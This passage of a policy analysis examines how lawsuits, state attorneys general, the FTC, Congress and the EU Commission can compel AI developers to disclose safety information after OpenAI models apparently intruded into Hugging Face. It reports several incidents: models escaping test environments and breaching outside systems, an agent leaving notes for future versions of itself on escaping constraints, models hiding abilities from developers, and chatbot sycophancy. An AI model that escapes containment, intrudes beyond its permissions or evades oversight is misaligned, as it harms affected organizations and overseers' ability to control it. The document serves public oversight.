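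In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman over her daughter's death, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports her claim that the chatbot's design led to the suicide. On October 16 Tech Justice Law, an organization that represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court appears to have decided whether any of these accusations against OpenAI is true.

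### The order for 20 million conversations

The largest known court order for a frontier developer's data came in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other newspapers joined. They sought ChatGPT conversations to see how often it reproduced their articles. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing details that could identify users. OpenAI objected that nearly all of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that the order threatened users' privacy. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

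OpenAI fought the order to hand over the conversations and lost, so this disclosure was clearly compelled. But the newspapers' lawyers and experts received the conversations under a protective order and may use them only for the case. If a search for copied articles turned up a user asking for help with a weapon, the lawyers would not be free to publish it.

The order still matters for safety cases because it makes it harder for a developer to argue that its logs are too large or too private to produce. A plaintiff who could show that a model's attacks on other companies were relevant might ask for the logs of every similar attack.

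### Internal research in the social-media trials

Like frontier developers, social media companies have their own researchers study whether their products are harmful, so they are a closer comparison than carmakers. Thousands of families and school districts have sued them, claiming that the companies designed their apps to be addictive and harmed young people's mental health.

In November 2025 lawyers for school districts disclosed a Meta study called Project Mercury in a court filing. In 2020 the company had found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. According to the filing, one employee compared this to tobacco companies keeping quiet about what they knew about cigarettes. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed and that the lawyers had quoted selectively.

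The first trial over an individual user's injuries began in Los Angeles early in 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, had started using YouTube and Instagram as a child. Jurors saw internal messages and research, including a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents in which parental supervision had little to do with whether teenagers could control their use. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified. On March 25 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in all. A day earlier a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state.

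The trials show that juries can understand a company's internal research and may punish the company for ignoring it. But disclosure through lawsuits can be slow. Project Mercury was five years old when the public learned of it. Much of the evidence about Instagram had been available since 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked thousands of pages to the press and Congress. The lawyers knew what kind of research to request partly because of her leak.

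### Can lawsuits reach what regulators can't?

Law professor Wendy Wagner has made the best-known argument that lawsuits can force information into the open. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) shows that American law seldom requires makers of hazardous products to produce information about them outside certain regulated activities. A company that looks for a danger and finds one may face costs that an ignorant competitor avoids. In *When All Else Fails*, Wagner (2006) argues that when manufacturers conceal what they know, lawsuits are sometimes the only way to make products safer.

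Discovery gives an injured person some of the powers of an investigating agency. *Discovery as Regulation* compares it to agency subpoenas for documents and argues that the benefits can extend beyond the case. In a 2005 shareholder suit over a $140 million payment to a departing Disney executive, the judge found Disney's directors not liable. Disney and other companies still changed how their boards worked because of what the documents revealed.

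Regulators and legislators can also learn from lawsuits. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Omniscient Agency Myth* cites the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device whose victims' lawsuits helped persuade Congress to act. The historian Lentacker describes how much scholars of the drug industry rely on documents from past cases, and warns that secrecy is eroding that record.

PFOA fits Wagner's theory well, since DuPont had a legal duty to report and regulators didn't know the company was violating it. Similarly, California officials would not know if a frontier AI developer left something alarming out of its internal-use summary, but a lawyer with access to the company's email might find out.

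Wagner's critics answer that lawsuits normally come after someone has been hurt. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* adds that regulation works better than lawsuits when a company is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. A developer that caused a $10 trillion disaster could not pay for it, and no document found afterward would undo it. The same work says that lawsuits can be a cheaper way to control very unlikely events, but this assumes that someone is left to sue and that the developer can pay.

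Lawsuits also don't expose near misses, because they require a plaintiff who was harmed. A model that hides its abilities from its developer may be very dangerous even if it hasn't injured anyone. The Hugging Face intrusion is a partial exception because it had a corporate victim. Hugging Face could sue and ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the complete log that Hugging Face has requested, though it might prefer to stay on good terms with a major developer.

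Economists also doubt that liability does much for safety. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that it may add little for many widely sold products, and the Cato Institute found a mixed record. These arguments concern how safe products become, not how much the public learns. Market pressure works only if customers can find out which products are dangerous. *Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation* (Stancil 2018) explains why the social benefits of discovery are hard to measure.

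Settlement is a more serious weakness. The Meltons' lawyer had uncovered GM's secret redesign months before the recall, but the family settled confidentially, which left other drivers unwarned. A private plaintiff's lawyer has to put the client first, and the client may need the money. Minnesota could insist on publishing the tobacco files because it was acting for the public.

The last objection is that lawsuits may teach companies not to write things down. An investigation that GM commissioned in 2014 found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. GM had also told staff in 2008 to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports. In 2025 former Meta researchers told the Senate that, after Haugen's leak, company lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied the allegation.

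A frontier developer could respond in the same way by running fewer tests or discussing bad results only in person. It can't avoid records altogether, because engineers need test logs to improve a model. The state frontier laws make avoiding records harder still. A developer must keep its unredacted documents for five years, and a lawyer who sues within that time can ask for the redacted passages.

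## Investigations by state attorneys general and the European Commission

A state attorney general can often demand a developer's files before suing anyone, while a private plaintiff usually has to defeat a motion to dismiss first. Every US state bans deceptive business practices, and the attorney general can usually order a company suspected of violations to produce documents or answer questions under oath. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similar powers, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. None of this requires a new AI law. The European Union has an AI law, which applies to American developers that sell their models in Europe.

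### How a broken promise becomes deception

Under the FTC's test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Most state laws are similar, so when a company makes a public promise about safety, officials have reason to ask whether it kept that promise.

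Texas applied its law to an AI company in 2024. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarized patients' records, and advertised a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000. The attorney general investigated and said the figure was probably inaccurate. Investigators had a specific number to check, as officials did with the security score that the defense contractor MORSECORP reported. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to tell customers how it defined and calculated such figures. SB 53 doesn't require that much detail about tests.

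In late September 2026, several frontier developers, including OpenAI, agreed with the White House on a nonbinding framework that includes independent audits. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball quotes an OpenAI executive saying that companies would have to make its commitments more specific. If they do, it will be easier to prove that a company broke one. A company could still argue that hardly any consumers read or rely on such documents.

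A company that receives a demand for records can negotiate over its scope or ask a judge to narrow it. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking Texas's demand for records from Media Matters, a group that had criticized the social network X, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI developer that had criticized a state's politicians might try the same argument, but it would be less convincing if the state were asking about a computer intrusion.

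### What the states have asked OpenAI

States were already investigating OpenAI when its models broke into Hugging Face. A coalition served the company with a subpoena on June 12, 2026. New York and Colorado were among the leaders, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of subjects, which included advertising, health data, children, and "model sycophancy," a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general about the investigation the next day, and none had answered when Fortune (2026) published its story.

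After the intrusion, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 others, all Republicans, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter dated August 3. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and protect whistleblowers. They also told it to stop prompting models to attempt advanced attacks in internal tests until it could show that it ran such tests responsibly. The letter contained no questions and no deadline for a reply.

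The attorneys general knew little that the public didn't. They relied on news reports and the companies' own accounts, including a report that an OpenAI agent had left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's constraints. Their letter could not force OpenAI to stop testing or hand anything over, but it put the company on notice, so a court could punish it for destroying relevant records.

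Alabama went further on August 20. Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests and set a deadline of 10 a.m. on September 14. OpenAI had to provide, among other things:

- the names of everyone involved in the test that led to the intrusion;
- a detailed description of the safety measures for that test, and the documents behind it;
- all materials on the unreleased model that took part;
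- documents on any other incident in which an OpenAI model entered a system without permission;
- the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and the related documents.

An OpenAI representative also had to swear that the response was complete. The company could withhold privileged documents but had to list them. Officials would learn far more from a full response than from an incident report under SB 53.

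The request for employees' names could help officials find witnesses, but it would also make OpenAI compile a list of its internal critics. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One had been the company's contact with two groups helping to review the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

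The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced the subpoena on August 24 and published it in full. Neither side appears to have published a response since, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline, won more time or objected.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation in September and announced a subpoena on October 1. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of a broader investigation of the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models. Bonta said developers were responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models "during model testing and development" as well as after release. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, but other laws may let Bonta investigate it.

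The day before Bonta's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified 100 outside organizations of misconduct by its models. Some of the models had bypassed an organization's security or might have disrupted an online service. The investigations may have encouraged OpenAI to publish the number, but no known subpoena required it to. The news would also have been hard to keep secret once 100 organizations had been told.

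### California's agreement with OpenAI

California's attorney general, Bonta, has leverage over OpenAI that most other attorneys general lack, because he supervises charities' assets and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When the company planned to become a more conventional business, he asked how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

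In October 2025 Bonta and the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, agreed not to oppose a revised plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the for-profit company and the power to appoint its board. The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release. On safety and security questions, the for-profit's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

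Other states have to connect the intrusion to consumers. Bonta could also ask whether the safety committee knew about the test, what it had been told about earlier escapes and whether it asked for stronger safeguards. If OpenAI broke the agreement, he could go to court. But there is no public sign that he has used the agreement in the current investigation. It doesn't require OpenAI to publish the committee's findings, and it gives California no similar power over Anthropic, Google or xAI.

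### The Federal Trade Commission's two tools

The FTC can order companies to answer questions for a study even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. On September 11, 2025, it sent such orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It gave them 45 days to explain, among other things, how they tested the chatbots for harm to children before and after release.

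The commission does not appear to have published a report on the answers. Its report on social media and video companies came out almost four years after it ordered them to provide information in December 2020, but its study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took one year. A chatbot report, if published, could compare seven companies' answers to the same questions, which lawsuits rarely do.

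The second tool is a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena and can lead to a lawsuit. A senior official told Reuters on September 30 that the FTC was investigating the whole industry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). On October 14 the FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC requested documents on security incidents and safeguards. The FTC also wanted marketing materials, presumably to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. It planned to make executives testify.

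OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Eight states sued OpenAI the day the FTC sent its demands, accusing the company of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

The commission also planned to send a demand to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and may have information about its clients that they haven't published. But METR depends on developers' cooperation, and developers may show evaluators less if they expect the government to obtain whatever they share.

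The FTC has investigated OpenAI without telling the public what it learned. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page demand the commission had sent the company about subjects including false statements by ChatGPT and a data leak. No case has followed. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks the order.

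These powers survived deregulation, but the president influences how the Federal Trade Commission uses them. In December 2025 the commission canceled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the administration's AI policy. Ten months later its chair, Andrew Ferguson, was co-leading the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which told developers to report incidents immediately. Reuters reports that Trump has called fears about AI a hoax but has also said the government can use existing laws against AI companies. If his position changes, the investigation could end before anyone outside it sees the evidence.

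### Congressional subpoenas

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses if the information could help Congress legislate, and a proposed law on frontier models easily meets that condition. Enforcement is slow because Congress usually has to ask the Justice Department to prosecute or a court to order compliance.

A congressional committee also has more freedom to publish than an agency. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, which includes publishing evidence in hearings and committee reports. In 2020, for example, House investigators released emails in which Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram to neutralize a competitor.

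No committee appears to have subpoenaed a frontier developer over the 2026 intrusions. The majority party controls most subpoenas, so Democrats will be able to issue them when they take the majority in January 2027.

### What the AI Act asks of American developers

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk." It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state frontier laws. The duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, whatever its revenue and wherever it is based.

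Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists risks such as help with biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that follow its safety chapter send three kinds of documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them:

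- **Framework:** how the company finds systemic risks and decides which are acceptable.
- **Model report:** what the company's tests found, what safeguards it chose and why it thinks release is justified, normally before the model reaches the market.
- **Incident reports:** a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

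Unlike SB 53, the five-day rule covers theft of model weights even if nobody gets hurt. It also mentions cyberattacks, so it seems intended to cover intrusions like the one at Hugging Face. There is no public record of whether OpenAI filed a report.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the law. Meta still has to follow the AI Act and show by other means that it does.

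Most of this information stays with officials. The Commission must protect trade secrets, and the code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies can also remove sensitive details from those summaries. European officials may therefore know more about an American model than anyone in California's government does, even though the public in both places gets much the same system card.

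The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until August 2, 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. It can now demand documents and access to a model, restrict the model, or take it off the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $2 billion in revenue could be fined up to $60 million, which is 60 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers.

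### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission had begun using these powers by early September. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), it asked some leading developers, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The companies' answers are confidential, but if they contain new facts, this is a good example of compelled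 disclosure, because officials had first seen what the companies would volunteer.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials also wanted to know whether the companies' models had breached any EU-based organizations.

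### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defense may be that the Commission has no authority over these incidents. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its developer puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests from which the models escaped. The exemption lets companies experiment without asking a regulator first, and reading it narrowly could discourage the safety tests that reveal dangerous abilities.

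The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions." *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which is about medical AI, notes that such testing can bring a project within the law. The Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape that reached Hugging Face's servers fits that definition poorly.

OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the Commission has a better argument about it than about the unreleased model. The Act requires a developer to assess the risks of a model it sells, and under the Commission's guidelines this duty covers the model's whole life, starting with its main training run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If OpenAI never sold the unreleased model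 in Europe, the Commission might have little power over it, however dangerous it was.

AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU considers the AI Act powerful enough because companies face the threat of huge fines or bans. But Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that legal experts question how far those powers extend. A court may have to decide, since a company can challenge a fine.

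### The American and European routes compared

| Who asked | Formal demand after the intrusion | What officials would have to show | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | August 20 | Deceptive or unconscionable conduct toward consumers | The full subpoena |
| California | Announced October 1 | A violation of state law | The announcement |
| FTC | October 14 | Deceptive or unfair conduct toward consumers | Confirmation that the demands exist, and an unnamed source's summary |
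| European Commission | By mid-October | A breach of the AI Act's duties | Officials' description of the topics |

None of the four has published an answer from OpenAI or Anthropic. Alabama acted fastest, issuing its subpoena 35 days after Hugging Face announced the breach, but results could take years. State attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on children in November 2021, and 33 states sued Meta almost two years later. The Commission opened its first case under its social media law, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. If the AI investigations take as long, the public may not see the results until late 2028, when the models that escaped will be several generations old.

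State attorneys general and the Commission can investigate different conduct. American consumer law has no exemption for testing, so Alabama can ask about an unreleased model. But it must connect the incident to consumers, and Hugging Face's loss of control over its own servers is not obviously consumer deception. The Commission can act without a false promise or a misled customer, because failing to assess a serious risk can itself be a violation. If the lawyers are right about the research exemption, though, American officials may be better placed to investigate what companies do before release.

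Both kinds of investigation are mostly secret while they last. California makes it a crime for officials to reveal confidential business information obtained by subpoena, except in certain official reports and legal proceedings. The FTC also keeps companies' files confidential, although it normally publishes a company's formal request to cancel a demand for information. An investigation that ends without a case may leave no public account of what officials found.

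A lawsuit can make evidence from an investigation public. The states' complaint against Meta quoted internal documents, and after Meta agreed to remove many of the redactions, the public learned that the company had received more than 1.1 million reports of children under 13 on Instagram since early 2019. An attorney general can also make publication of a company's documents a condition of a settlement, as Minnesota did with the tobacco companies. The Commission would probably publish any decision to fine a developer, with confidential passages removed. It can also make a developer's promised safeguards binding, but its duty to protect trade secrets makes a document release on the scale of Minnesota's unlikely.
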